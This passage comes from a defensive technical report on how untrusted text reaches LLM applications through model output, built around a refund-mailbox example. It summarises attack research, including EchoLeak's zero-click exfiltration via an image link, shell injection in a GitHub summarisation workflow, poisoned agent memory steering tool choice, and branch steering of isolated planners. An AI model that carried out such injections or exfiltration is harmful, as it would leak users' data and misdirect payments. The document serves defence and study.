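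In some systems, the model is meant to output code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe earlier research on chatbots that turn a user's question into a database query and run it. A plain-language request for the contents of the users table became a query that returned every row. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so the user effectively could too. Instructions in the prompt not to delete or change records were not a reliable safeguard, because a further prompt injection could override them. Limits on the account's permissions would still apply after such an injection.

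In other cases, the output is supposed to be plain text, but another program treats part of it as code. A researcher showed this with the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The model answered with web code, and the page ran it instead of displaying it. The code could read the user's login token. The usual fix is to encode the text for the place where it will appear, so that a browser displays a script without running it.

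A web address can also cause trouble if a program fetches it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application in which a model could make the server request web addresses, including ones that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach. Susceptibility varied substantially across five scenarios and seven models. A shop that switches models might see fewer bad requests, but the server would still fetch whatever address the new model supplied.

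Two cases show how this happens in widely used software. The first concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted email could make it send private data to an outsider. The attack evaded a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links. Copilot's output then included an image link whose address contained the private data. The software displaying the output fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything.

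Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the repair in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw is therefore evidence that the route existed in a finished product with several defences, but not that anyone used it to steal data.

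In the second case, the model could only return text. GitHub publishes starter workflows for developers to copy, and one of them summarised new bug reports. It gave a report's title and body to a model, then inserted the model's summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. Wang and colleagues found that a quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text in the command early. The shell would then run what followed as a command, with access to a token that allowed changes to the project's bug reports. Anyone who could submit a report could try to influence the summary.

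GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary to the shell as a variable, so the shell no longer parses it as part of the command. But 93 of TaintAWI's 519 findings were copies of the old version in other projects. Wang and colleagues don't report any attacks on these copies. The model controls the comment's wording even in the corrected template, so a false or abusive summary would still appear under the project's name.

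GitHub's *script injections* page warns developers that even branch names and email addresses can contain text that a script will run. Model output needs the same caution, which many developers apparently don't take. Of the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable, 393 used the same text-only component, GitHub's ai-inference. In 419 of the 496, the outsider's influence passed through model output into a later script or operation. Taking away a model's tools is therefore not enough if a script uses its output without checking it. These counts don't measure how common the flaw is among bounded components elsewhere, because copied templates inflate them and the sample contains only workflows that call a model.

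### Text that another model reads

A second model can also act as an interpreter, but it has no fixed grammar that would let a programmer mark certain characters as harmless. If the first model copies a planted instruction into its answer, the second may follow it. This is most dangerous when the second model has tools and the first was supposed to protect it from untrusted text.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that a quarantined model pass web content to the planner only in a strict, data-only format. How well this protects the planner depends on which fields the format allows. A date or a price leaves almost no room for an instruction, but a free-text field called "summary" could contain a paragraph of instructions. When a value has to be text, the dual model pattern can keep it out of the planner's context by giving the planner only a variable name.

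The first version of the mailbox uses only one model. If the shop later adds a second to read the week's replies and suggest changes to its refund rules, a customer's email quoted in a reply could influence those suggestions. The reply could also reach a model outside the shop's control, such as the customer's own email assistant.

### Memory that a later run reads

Stored output is easy to overlook because it is used some time after it is written. The store can be an ordinary database, not only a dedicated memory feature. In the database research that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, an attacker added an ordinary-looking record that contained an instruction. When another user later asked the chatbot for job postings, the model read the record and could answer that there were none.

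Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested how stored instructions affect an agent's later choice of tools. They took 36 tools from each of two agent-building frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a safe and a risky variant. In the first phase, an ordinary-looking interaction caused the agent to save an instruction, such as to always use a particular tool. Next, they cleared the conversation so that only the stored memory could explain any difference in the agent's tool choices. They then gave the agent a harmless task in a new session and recorded which tools it called.

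They ran the same tasks with an empty memory and with harmless memories, and the agents never chose the risky tool or broke the required order of steps. An order violation might mean transferring money before an audit that should have come first. The LangChain results were:

| Condition | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or harmless memory, either violation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
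| Malicious memory, risky tool chosen | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Malicious memory, steps in unsafe order | 69.4% | 61.1% | 63.9% |
| Risky tool chosen, memory summarised before storage | 63.9% | 61.1% | 63.9% |
| Risky tool chosen, separate stores and a priority rule | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |

The LlamaIndex results were similar, with 97.2% to 100% for the choice of tool and 52.8% to 66.7% for the order. The influence lasted for more than 30 rounds of interaction. When the testers told the agent to correct its behaviour within a session, it returned to the risky tool in later tasks because the earlier instruction was still in memory.

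Summarising the interaction before storing it helped only because the summary dropped the instruction in about a third of the trials. Whenever the instruction survived, the agent followed it. In the last condition, the testers stored the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately and told the model that the rules took priority. This was very effective for two of the models with LangChain. With LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini still chose the risky tool in 5.6% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 58.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 100%. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to models following the preference even though the rule was also in their context.

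The attack depended little on the instruction in the tests' standard prompt to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. Removing that sentence lowered the rate only to 94.4% for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and left Gemini 2.5 Flash at 100%. A more serious limitation is that the agents chose their own tools, which a bounded component can't do, so the percentages don't carry over to the mailbox. The models tested are also no longer the latest.

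The mechanism could still affect the mailbox if the shop gave it a memory. Suppose the model writes a note about each customer, and the controller adds the note to the prompt when that customer writes again. An email could lead the model to record that the customer is entitled to $50 whenever a parcel arrives late, which might make every later amount too high. If the model could also set a "verified customer" field that lets a claim skip a check, the stored value would affect a later payment even if no model read it again. In either case, deleting the original email would not remove the influence. The reviewer has to find out who can write to the memory, which runs read it, and how to remove a bad entry.

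### Text on which a person bases an approval

When a person has to approve an action, the model doesn't make that decision, but it may supply most of the information the person relies on. The model might leave out an awkward detail or describe a doubtful claim as routine. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend pausing for human approval before financial transactions and other irreversible actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

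A high approval rate is hard to interpret. In *Blueprint First*, engineers accepted around 60% of the drafts unchanged. Those drafts may have been good, or some engineers may not have checked them carefully.

In the mailbox example, a staff member receives both the original email and the model's record, so they can notice if a $12 claim has become a $150 one. But someone with many cases may read only the record's four fields. The controller could add the order's price, the customer's name and any earlier refunds from the shop's database, none of which the model can alter. It should also show the exact payment it will make, including whose card will receive the money. Otherwise the staff member could approve a refund to the customer in the email while the program pays the customer whose order number the model returned.

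The model's output also determines which cases a person sees. A false claim for $50 never reaches the staff, however careful they are.

### Failures, retries, length and delay

A program can also react to how a model call went, without using the answer's content. Developers often add this behaviour late, as error handling, so tracing only the returned fields will miss it.

Del Rosario and colleagues describe agents that revise their plans after a failed step, for example by trying another tool or changing later steps. Replanning makes an agent more robust, but it also means that anyone who can make a step fail can trigger a new plan. If the planner reads an error message containing untrusted text, it loses the isolation that the original plan depended on.

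Retries can turn a small fault into a large one. As written, the mailbox's loop cannot pay twice for one message, but it could if the shop added a rule that restarts the processing of an email after any error, up to three times. Say the model returns a record with a $48 refund and a reply containing a link that the mail server rejects. The controller pays, fails to send the reply, and starts again. If the model returns the same record each time, the shop makes four payments, or $192 in total. The program could avoid this by logging each payment and checking the log before paying. Retries can also leak private information if an outsider can observe them.

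An error without a retry may be just as disruptive. If the model returns an order number that doesn't exist, the card lookup may fail. If nothing catches the error, the loop stops and all the remaining emails wait.

If a program cuts off long messages, a message's length can change its meaning. For example, a reply might promise $150 "if our staff confirm the claim". If a 200-token limit cuts the reply just before that condition, the promise becomes unconditional.

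Delay matters because the mailbox handles one email at a time. With 1,000 emails a day, it has about 86 seconds for each. If some emails take the model so long that the average exceeds this, a backlog builds up. A time limit would fix the backlog, but if the controller passes every email that exceeds the limit to a person, outsiders can fill the staff's queue by sending such emails. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this kind of exhaustion, including exhaustion caused by very long inputs and resource-intensive loops of tool calls, among the threats to a system's availability.

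### The refund mailbox, route by route

The table applies the procedure to the first version of the mailbox and notes where a likely addition would open a new route. The reply is riskier than it looks, because the controller sends it to whatever address the email gives as its sender, and senders can forge that address if the shop's mail server doesn't check it. An outsider might then use the mailbox to send a stranger a misleading message from the shop's real account. A leak like the one in Copilot is less likely, because the mailbox's model reads only the shop's instructions and one email, so it has little private information to reveal.

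| Route | Where it occurs in the mailbox | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that selects a branch | The category, and the test of whether the amount is at most $50 | "Delivery question" denies a valid $12 refund. An amount of $51 sends the same claim to a person. |
| Argument of a fixed call | The order number and amount in the payment, and the text of the reply | Another customer's order number sends that customer up to $50. An amount of $48 overpays a $12 claim by $36. |
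| Text that another program interprets | The reply in the recipient's mail program | The mail program may fetch an image or display a link to a fraudulent site. |
| Text that another model reads | None inside the program, but the recipient's email assistant may read the reply | The assistant may follow an instruction in the reply. |
| Memory that a later run reads | None yet, but customer notes would add one | A false note raises a customer's later refunds. |
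| Text on which a person bases an approval | The record that staff receive for refunds above $50 | A hurried employee approves up to $200, possibly to the wrong customer's card. |
| Failures, retries, length and delay | Order lookup, sending of replies, the 200-token limit and the waiting time | An unknown order number stops the loop. With three retries added, a rejected reply turns one $48 refund into four. |

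## Protecting branches that depend on model output

The mailbox's programmer could write every path in advance because each email calls for one of a few responses. An agent that operates a computer screen has to handle many more situations. Suppose a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. The browser may be open or closed, it may already show a weather site, and a cookie notice may cover the page. An ordinary agent loop handles this by checking the screen before every step, but then any text on the screen can influence its next action.

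Foerster and colleagues tested an alternative in which a planner that never sees the screen writes the whole program before anything runs. The planner has to include a branch for every situation it can foresee, because it can't revise the program later without reading untrusted material. A component that does see the screen has to evaluate the condition for each branch.

### Observe, verify, act

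Foerster and colleagues call their planning method NOVA. Its standing instructions tell the planner to build each stage of the program from three parts:

1. Observe. A quarantined model describes the screen, or code reads the text of the page.
2. Verify. Another quarantined call compares the description with a situation the planner predicted, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act. The program takes the branch written for that answer, which may involve asking a quarantined model where a button is and clicking there.

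In simplified form, part of such a program looks like this:

```
seen = describe_screen()
if matches(seen, "a cookie notice is visible") == "OK":
    spot = find("the button that accepts cookies")
    click(spot)
```

The quarantined model can't call `click`, but its answer to the second line determines whether the click happens, and its answer to the third determines where. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the answer a control signal.

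An attacker can influence the model output that a branch depends on without planting an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation, and proposes that an agent's decision should stay the same when someone alters data that is irrelevant to the task. That condition would prevent a hidden line in an email from changing a refund decision, but not a false claim that a kettle arrived broken, because the decision is supposed to depend on that claim.

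Foerster and colleagues counted the branches in several hundred plans. The averages per plan were:

| | AgentDojo, typed tools | Computer use, general prompt | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

The unfamiliar environment explains only part of the growth from 3.7 to 39.7 branches. Plans for the same computer tasks had 11.3 branches under a general prompt, and the rest of the increase came from NOVA's instructions to check more and prepare more fallbacks. Roughly half the steps in a plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion. The 1.9 figure for AgentDojo is doubtful. In the same analysis, 79.4% of AgentDojo's conditions are classed as depending only on values inside the plan, which would leave about 0.8.

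Twenty-four yes-or-no conditions allow up to 2<sup>24</sup> paths, or about 17 million. Nesting makes the actual number much smaller, but a person still couldn't review every path.

### What planning without the screen costs

The tests used OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps for the undefended agents. Foerster and colleagues first recorded which tasks each model solved in one attempt as an ordinary agent. They then gave the same model the quarantined role in a NOVA plan:

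| Quarantined model and tasks | Undefended, one attempt | NOVA, one attempt | NOVA, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 109 tasks it had solved | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five |
| OpenCUA-32B, the 76 tasks it had solved | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) in five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the 60 tasks it had solved | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) in five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 tasks with automatic scoring | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three |

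According to the paper's abstract, NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures compare several attempts with one. The 57% is Claude's 62 tasks out of 109; its first-attempt figure was 28%. The 19% is a relative gain, from 24.4% to 29.0%, and both rates include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. Without those tasks and with one attempt each, the small model did slightly worse with NOVA than without it.

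A score over several attempts counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is reasonable for changing a font, because the user can discard the failures, but it is a poor guide for consequential actions, since a failed attempt may already have sent a message or paid someone.

The choice of planner affected results more than the choice of quarantined model, which processes the screen. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the three quarantined models solved between 65.0% and 68.3% within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues tested nine planners on a set of 17 tasks, the number solved ranged from 4 to 12, with GPT-5 solving the most. All of these models date from 2025, so a current planner might lose less performance.

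NOVA's plans run on CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which the planner writes its program once. On the 17 tasks, this setup used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An adaptation of Costa and colleagues' FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again before each step with the full history. The adaptation also had to let the planner see yes-or-no answers, which FIDES normally hides. Enough of those answers could reveal everything on the screen, so the adaptation limited the number of calls and let the planner use each stored value at most five times.

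### How branch steering works

Branch steering uses false data to send an approved plan down a branch the attacker prefers. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two versions. In one, an advertisement imitated a notice that browsing plans routinely dismiss, and clicking it took the agent to a site the attacker had chosen. In the other, small changes to an image made the quarantined model pick the wrong link and give a plausible reason.

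They tried two defences based on redundancy. The first gave another model the page's underlying structure and asked whether the proposed click matched it. The second added a model from a different company, which compared the answer with the screenshot. The results for the imitated notice were:

| Check | Attacks flagged | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure, against a simple advertisement | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
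| Page structure and screenshot, against a more flexible advertisement | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Most of the false alarms concerned real cookie notices. The altered image evaded even the stricter check, which raised total token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues showed the image attack on one page with one small open model, so it demonstrates that the check can fail but not how often. Some attacks with the simple advertisement failed because the plan searched only for buttons, and that kind of advertisement couldn't contain a real button.

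The harm that false answers can do depends on what the plan already contains. One false answer is enough to send the agent to the wrong site or make it abandon the task. An attacker can redirect a bank transfer only if the plan already includes one, the user is logged in, and at least two false answers fit together, for example about the recipient and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads private data and sends data out.

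The mailbox is easier to attack than this. Its program always contains a payment, and a single model call supplies the category, the order number and the amount, so one misleading email can make all three consistent. Foerster and colleagues also assume that attackers can roughly predict a plan, because planners tend to solve similar tasks in similar ways. The mailbox's branches never change, and a customer could work out the $50 threshold from which claims take longer.

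Isolation still prevents an attacker from adding an action, but only while the planner reads nothing untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a system of three agents, each with its own isolated planner, that had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Text planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent put that text into its request to the third, whose planner treated it as trusted and added a step to email an outsider. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% when the agents passed data through a separate channel.

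### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues built a system called COBRA that accepts the need for branches and restricts what can happen inside each one. It settles the restrictions before any untrusted data arrives:

1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available operations, which the user has approved. A description of a website might list "approve a loan", with the address the request goes to and the fields it carries.
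2. The planner writes the program. If the task needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it now.
3. Ordinary code reads the program and records every branch, its alternatives and the variable in its condition.
4. The planner goes through this fixed structure and assigns each branch its permitted destinations and tools, with limits on the values of particular fields.

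When the running program needs information from the screen, the quarantined model must return a value of the declared type, such as a number or a date, or report that the information isn't visible. Code then evaluates the condition and applies the limits of the chosen branch and of any branch that encloses it. The branch's permissions expire when the program leaves it, so an address that was allowed while the agent compared prices may be forbidden when it pays.

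Two proxies (programs that stand between the agent and the network) check what the agent sends. One inspects web requests, and the other inspects calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Zingrillo and colleagues put the checks there because the same click might open a tab or confirm a transfer, but the resulting request contains an address and values that code can compare with the limits. If the active branch permits a price of $40, the proxy blocks a request with $80 in the price field.

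COBRA's protection depends heavily on how detailed its website descriptions are. Without an approved description of a website, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, an earlier benchmark of attacks on web agents, this stopped the five attacks that went to another site but none of the 14 that misused a different operation on the same site. With descriptions of the sites' operations, COBRA stopped all 19. Websites rarely publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that generates them automatically, but a person still has to review its output. It covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. A shop that writes its own controller is in a better position because it already knows its own operations and their fields.

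### What the 0% figure covers

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on a benchmark of their own, STEER-Bench. It has 101 tasks, in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and drug dosage, which give 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones. All the systems used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to look at the screen, and GPT-5 was the planner wherever there was one:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
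| Ordinary agent loop | 94.4% |
| Isolated planner without limits on branches | 89.5% |
| COBRA with the relevant protection switched off | 87.6% |
| Complete COBRA | 0% |

Zingrillo and colleagues could compare COBRA with the ordinary loop and the isolated planner on only 74 of the 199 cases, because those two designs lack some of COBRA's functions. The two rates are not exact fractions of 74 and seem to be averages that weight each group of attacks by its full size, so they are best read as "around nine in ten". The comparison with the protection switched off is more informative. It used all 199 cases and shows that most of the attacks would have worked without that specific defence.

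COBRA kept 97% of the isolated planner's success on harmless tasks. It wrongly blocked four of the 138 harmless cases, all because limits from nested branches combined too strictly. The 97% is relative to the isolated planner's success rate, so COBRA can still fail many tasks. On 361 more varied desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. A GPT-5 planner with UI-TARS completed 36.8%, against 23.5% for UI-TARS alone, but GPT-5 is also a much stronger model. Merging five candidate plans into one program raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105. The merged program keeps the alternatives from all five plans, so it has more routes that need limits.

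The 0% depends on what counts as a successful attack. Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the targeted action violates the limits active at that point, and the proxies are designed to block exactly those violations. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a kettle if it costs at most $50, and a false price on the page leads it to buy a bad one for $48 from a permitted shop. The attacker has chosen the branch, but the purchase breaks no limit and wouldn't count. The results table uses a slightly different definition, in which the targeted action has to reach the network, so it is unclear how the benchmark would score an attack that got through because the planner had set a limit too loosely.

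COBRA also falls short of data-flow integrity as the paper defines it, because an attacker's value that satisfies the limits can still select a branch. The system does more to restrict the consequences of branch steering than to prevent it.

STEER-Bench also assumes a weaker attacker than Foerster and colleagues do, one who knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it. An attacker who knew the limits could aim for the most profitable action within them. This is a serious gap for the mailbox, where the same code handles every email and customers can learn from each reply.

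Some effects don't reach the proxies in a form they can check. An email program may send mail through a different protocol, and a desktop program may write directly to a file. A checkout request may list the items without the total, so there is no price to compare. An abusive comment may go to the same address with the same fields as a harmless one. An outside server may receive a permitted call and do something harmful with it. Across four published benchmarks with 1,312 attacks, COBRA blocked all 1,259 that its developers considered within its scope. Isolating the planner stopped 30 of the remaining 53, leaving 23 outside both protections. Even for attacks within COBRA's scope, these results don't prove that the true success rate is zero.

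### Making a wrong choice acceptable

Limits make a branch safer, but the model still selects which branch runs, and it will sometimes select the wrong one. The builder should therefore make sure the result of each branch is acceptable even when the branch runs by mistake. This is a stricter test than whether the branch handles its intended cases correctly.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) helps to show why a better model can't replace this work. It compares an agent with a reference that runs the same plan but uses a model that never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent has relative integrity if, for every sequence of actions an attacker can make it take, some text would make the reference take the same sequence. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as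 well and the agent obeys, it fails the test, because the reference never pays twice. If the instruction is to change the payee to Mallory and the agent obeys, it passes, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the attacker had written that name in the payee field.

A pass of that kind means that the weakness is in the plan, where Dongol says it should be fixed, but it doesn't make the payment safe. The mailbox has the same weakness. An attacker gains no more from a hidden instruction to enter $50 than from an ordinary sentence claiming that $50 is due. A model that resisted every injection would still return 50 after reading that claim, and only a comparison with the shop's own records would reveal that the order cost $12.

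The shop can add that comparison to the branch that pays, and replace the model's reply with messages written in advance:

```
if out.category == "refund request":
    order = orders_of(email.sender).get(out.order)
    if order and out.amount <= min(50, order.price - order.refunded):
        pay(order.card, out.amount)
        send(email.sender, PAID)
    else:
        pass_to_person(email, out)
        send(email.sender, UNDER_REVIEW)
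else:
    send(email.sender, NOT_TREATED_AS_REFUND)
```

The limits come from the database, which an email can't alter. If the model returns $48 for the $12 order, the claim now goes to a person. If it returns another customer's order number, the lookup fails and that claim also goes to a person. Someone who forges a customer's address can at worst cause a refund to that customer's own card.

A customer who falsely claims that a $12 item arrived damaged can still get $12 back one time, and the shop has to decide whether to accept that loss. Before the change, 1,000 emails in a day could have cost the shop up to $50,000. Now the loss can't exceed what customers have paid for their orders, as long as the code records each refund before it reads the next email. A daily limit on total refunds would help against many false claims at once.

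Sending a case to a person takes time and delays the refund. That is acceptable for one email but perhaps not for several hundred, so the shop should track how many cases are sent to a person.

The branch without a refund needs a different kind of protection. If the model misclassifies a valid refund claim as a delivery question, there is no payment request for a limit to block. The shop should therefore use this branch's message to tell the customer that it hasn't treated the email as a refund request and how to reach a person. The customer can then still get the refund, though later.

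The mailbox has three paths, so one person can apply this test to all of them. For longer programs, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, automate part of the work. Their software turns a plan into a state machine and labels each state with the tools called so far and the sources of the values. A model checker (a program that examines every possible path) then tests rules such as

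**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "in every state on every path", so this rule forbids any path that sends money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Before any tool runs, the checker returns any path that breaks the rule, and the planner tries to repair the program. A suitable rule for the mailbox would require every path to a payment to first confirm who placed the order. *SPA* (2026) also checks plans in advance, using a restricted language in which code can determine what each action depends on, including through conditions.

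The model checker can't test amounts that are known only when the program runs, and it may reject a safe plan because it simplifies loops. But tracking values only at runtime can miss the effect of a branch that the program didn't take. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show that CaMeL marks a variable as affected only if the program takes the branch that changes it. Their example leaks a secret, but a similar gap could affect a safety check. Suppose the mailbox sets `hold` to true when the model reports a suspicious email. If the model reports nothing, `hold` keeps its initial value, false, and looks trustworthy, although the model's answer determined it.

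Some branches fail the test no matter what limits the builder adds. If the shop let customers ask by email for a refund to a different card, the code couldn't tell whose card it was, and anyone who could forge a customer's email address could collect that customer's refund. The shop should leave that branch out of the program and ask customers to log in to change the card.

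## Limiting what a model output can carry

Limits on a branch reduce the damage a wrong answer can do. A builder can also reduce the number of answers a model can give, so that an attacker has fewer to choose from and a reviewer has fewer to check. The mailbox's original format allows far more answers than the shop needs.

### How constrained decoding works

Software usually enforces a format through constrained decoding. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one token. With constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a valid answer to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and picks from those tokens.

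At the start of the mailbox's category field, the software permits only tokens that begin one of the four category names. Once the model has produced "delivery", it can only continue with "question". In the amount field, the software permits digits and then whatever ends the field. Some implementations can't enforce a range such as 1 to 200 this way, and an answer that reaches its token limit may stop halfway through the record, so the controller should check the record again when generation ends.

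The software never compares the answer with the email or the shop's database, so it accepts an amount of $48 for a $12 order. The format can also hide doubt. Suppose that, for an unclear email, an unconstrained model would start its answer with "I", as in "I can't tell", with probability 0.6. The first token of "refund request" has probability 0.10, and those of the remaining three categories have 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. After the software removes everything else and rescales, the four probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The model now returns "refund request" half the time, or every time at temperature zero, and the record looks the same as a confident one. A format should therefore include a value for doubtful cases. In the mailbox, "other" can be that value if the controller passes those emails to a person.

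Untrusted text can also shift a choice between fixed options. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that generates no text and returns only a choice and a probability for each option. In each of 510 cases, Jev could finish the user's task, call the user's tool again or call a tool the attacker wanted. Planted instructions raised the average probability of the attacker's option by 0.043, but Jev selected it in only nine cases (1.8%). When a demand to ignore all previous instructions was added, Jev never selected it. An attacker who could see the probabilities and try 24 variations succeeded in 3.5% of cases.

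Most of the successful attacks came where the choice was already close or where the attacker had written most of the text that Jev read. In the 468 cases where neither was true, the attacker succeeded once. The second condition applies to the mailbox, because the sender writes the whole email. These rates don't carry over to a language model under constrained decoding, because Jev works differently. The attacks also consisted of instructions rather than false claims.

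### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

A format can do more for security when one model passes values to another. In the dual model pattern, the planner sees only variable names, so it can't base a decision on anything the quarantined model has read. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax this rule. Their quarantined model can send the acting model four types of value:

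- integers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a fixed set of texts that the developer has checked

Jacob and colleagues argue that the values a quarantined model may pass to the acting model can't contain an instruction. The quarantined model may combine several of these values in a record or a short list. It may also store free text in a variable that the acting model can't read. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar exception in FIDES for values that have only a few possible options.

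Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. The first shops online, where a hostile product review could misdirect it. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median scores and the number of reviews.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reduces the other person's messages to a list of time slots, which the acting model compares with the user's calendar. In the attack, the other person asks for the private details in that calendar.

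The third agent repairs software. Its quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a bug category, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code. For each place, the list gives a file number, the first and last lines, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planner that hasn't seen the report uses this record to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, returns only the number of the best plan.

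| Agent and model | Utility, undefended | Utility, restricted types | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents showed no measurable drop in performance, because scores and time slots contain nearly everything those tasks need. The repair agent succeeded about a third less often, because bug reports often explain in ordinary language what should have happened, and a list of line numbers can't convey that. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a good format for this agent.

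The zero results cover only attacks that give the model a new task, such as leaving the product page or creating an extra file. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model, so a false number can still pass. If a review dishonestly praises a bad kettle, the quarantined model may correctly rate the review's support for the kettle at 9 out of 10. Taking the median rating protects the shopper from one such review but not from a majority of them. Similarly, a bug report could blame a working password check. The quarantined model might then return the right file and lines for that check, and the acting model might weaken the check.

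### Counting the possible outputs

A format's capacity is the largest amount of information that one output can carry. According to *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs:

C = log<sub>2</sub> N

One bit corresponds to a choice between two outputs, and each further bit doubles the number of possible outputs. If a record has several independent fields, their numbers of possible values multiply and their bits add. Bits also add over calls, so if each call can carry at most C bits, *n* calls can carry at most *n* × C bits.

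Researchers mostly use this count to limit how much secret data a program can leak. The count also limits how much an untrusted input can influence a program through the model's output. *Quantification of integrity* (2014) calls the untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs contamination, and treats it as the counterpart of leakage.

For the mailbox, the calculation assumes whole-dollar amounts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token of the reply then carries up to 16.6 bits, so 200 tokens carry up to 3,322:

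| Field | Possible values at first | Bits at first | Bits after the changes below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Order number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Amount | 200 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Reply | 100,000<sup>200</sup> | 3,322 | 3 |
| Total | | 3,351.5 | 5 |

The reply accounts for 99% of the total. Most possible token sequences are gibberish, so sensible replies carry much less information, but the upper limit holds whatever the model writes.

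To reduce the total, the shop can identify the order from its own records. If the sender's address belongs to a customer with exactly one recent order, the controller uses that order. Otherwise it passes the email to a person. The refund is the part of the price that the shop hasn't already paid back, and the $50 limit still applies. The model chooses the reply from eight templates about matters such as delivery times, while code still selects the messages about payments.

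This leaves four categories and eight templates, or 32 possible records, so each record can carry at most 5 bits. At 1,000 emails a day, the daily maximum falls from about 3.35 million bits to 5,000. The shop can also run its controller on one test email with each of the 32 records and check every result, which it could never do with the original format.

One drawback of the changes is that a customer who wants $8 for one broken cup might get back the price of the whole set, so the shop should probably send orders with several items to a person. The count also leaves out influence that doesn't pass through the model. For example, the controller now uses the sender's address to choose the order, and an outsider can forge that address.

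A rejected answer also counts as an output. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a filter that lets through a declared set of values and refuses everything else. With |D| declared values, its capacity is log<sub>2</sub>(|D| + 1) bits per message, where the added 1 is for a refusal. If the mailbox passes every failed model call to a person, it has 33 outcomes and a capacity of 5.04 bits.

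### A menu of three words

An even smaller format appears in a design by Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, which describes a system for running agents from a group at Amazon. In their example, an agent that sorts bug reports has to act on web pages that anyone can edit. The agent doesn't read a page itself but calls a program, which does the following:

1. It fetches the page and gives it to a new model that has no network access and no access to the project's files.
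2. It asks that model one question, such as whether the page reports a new fault in a particular component.
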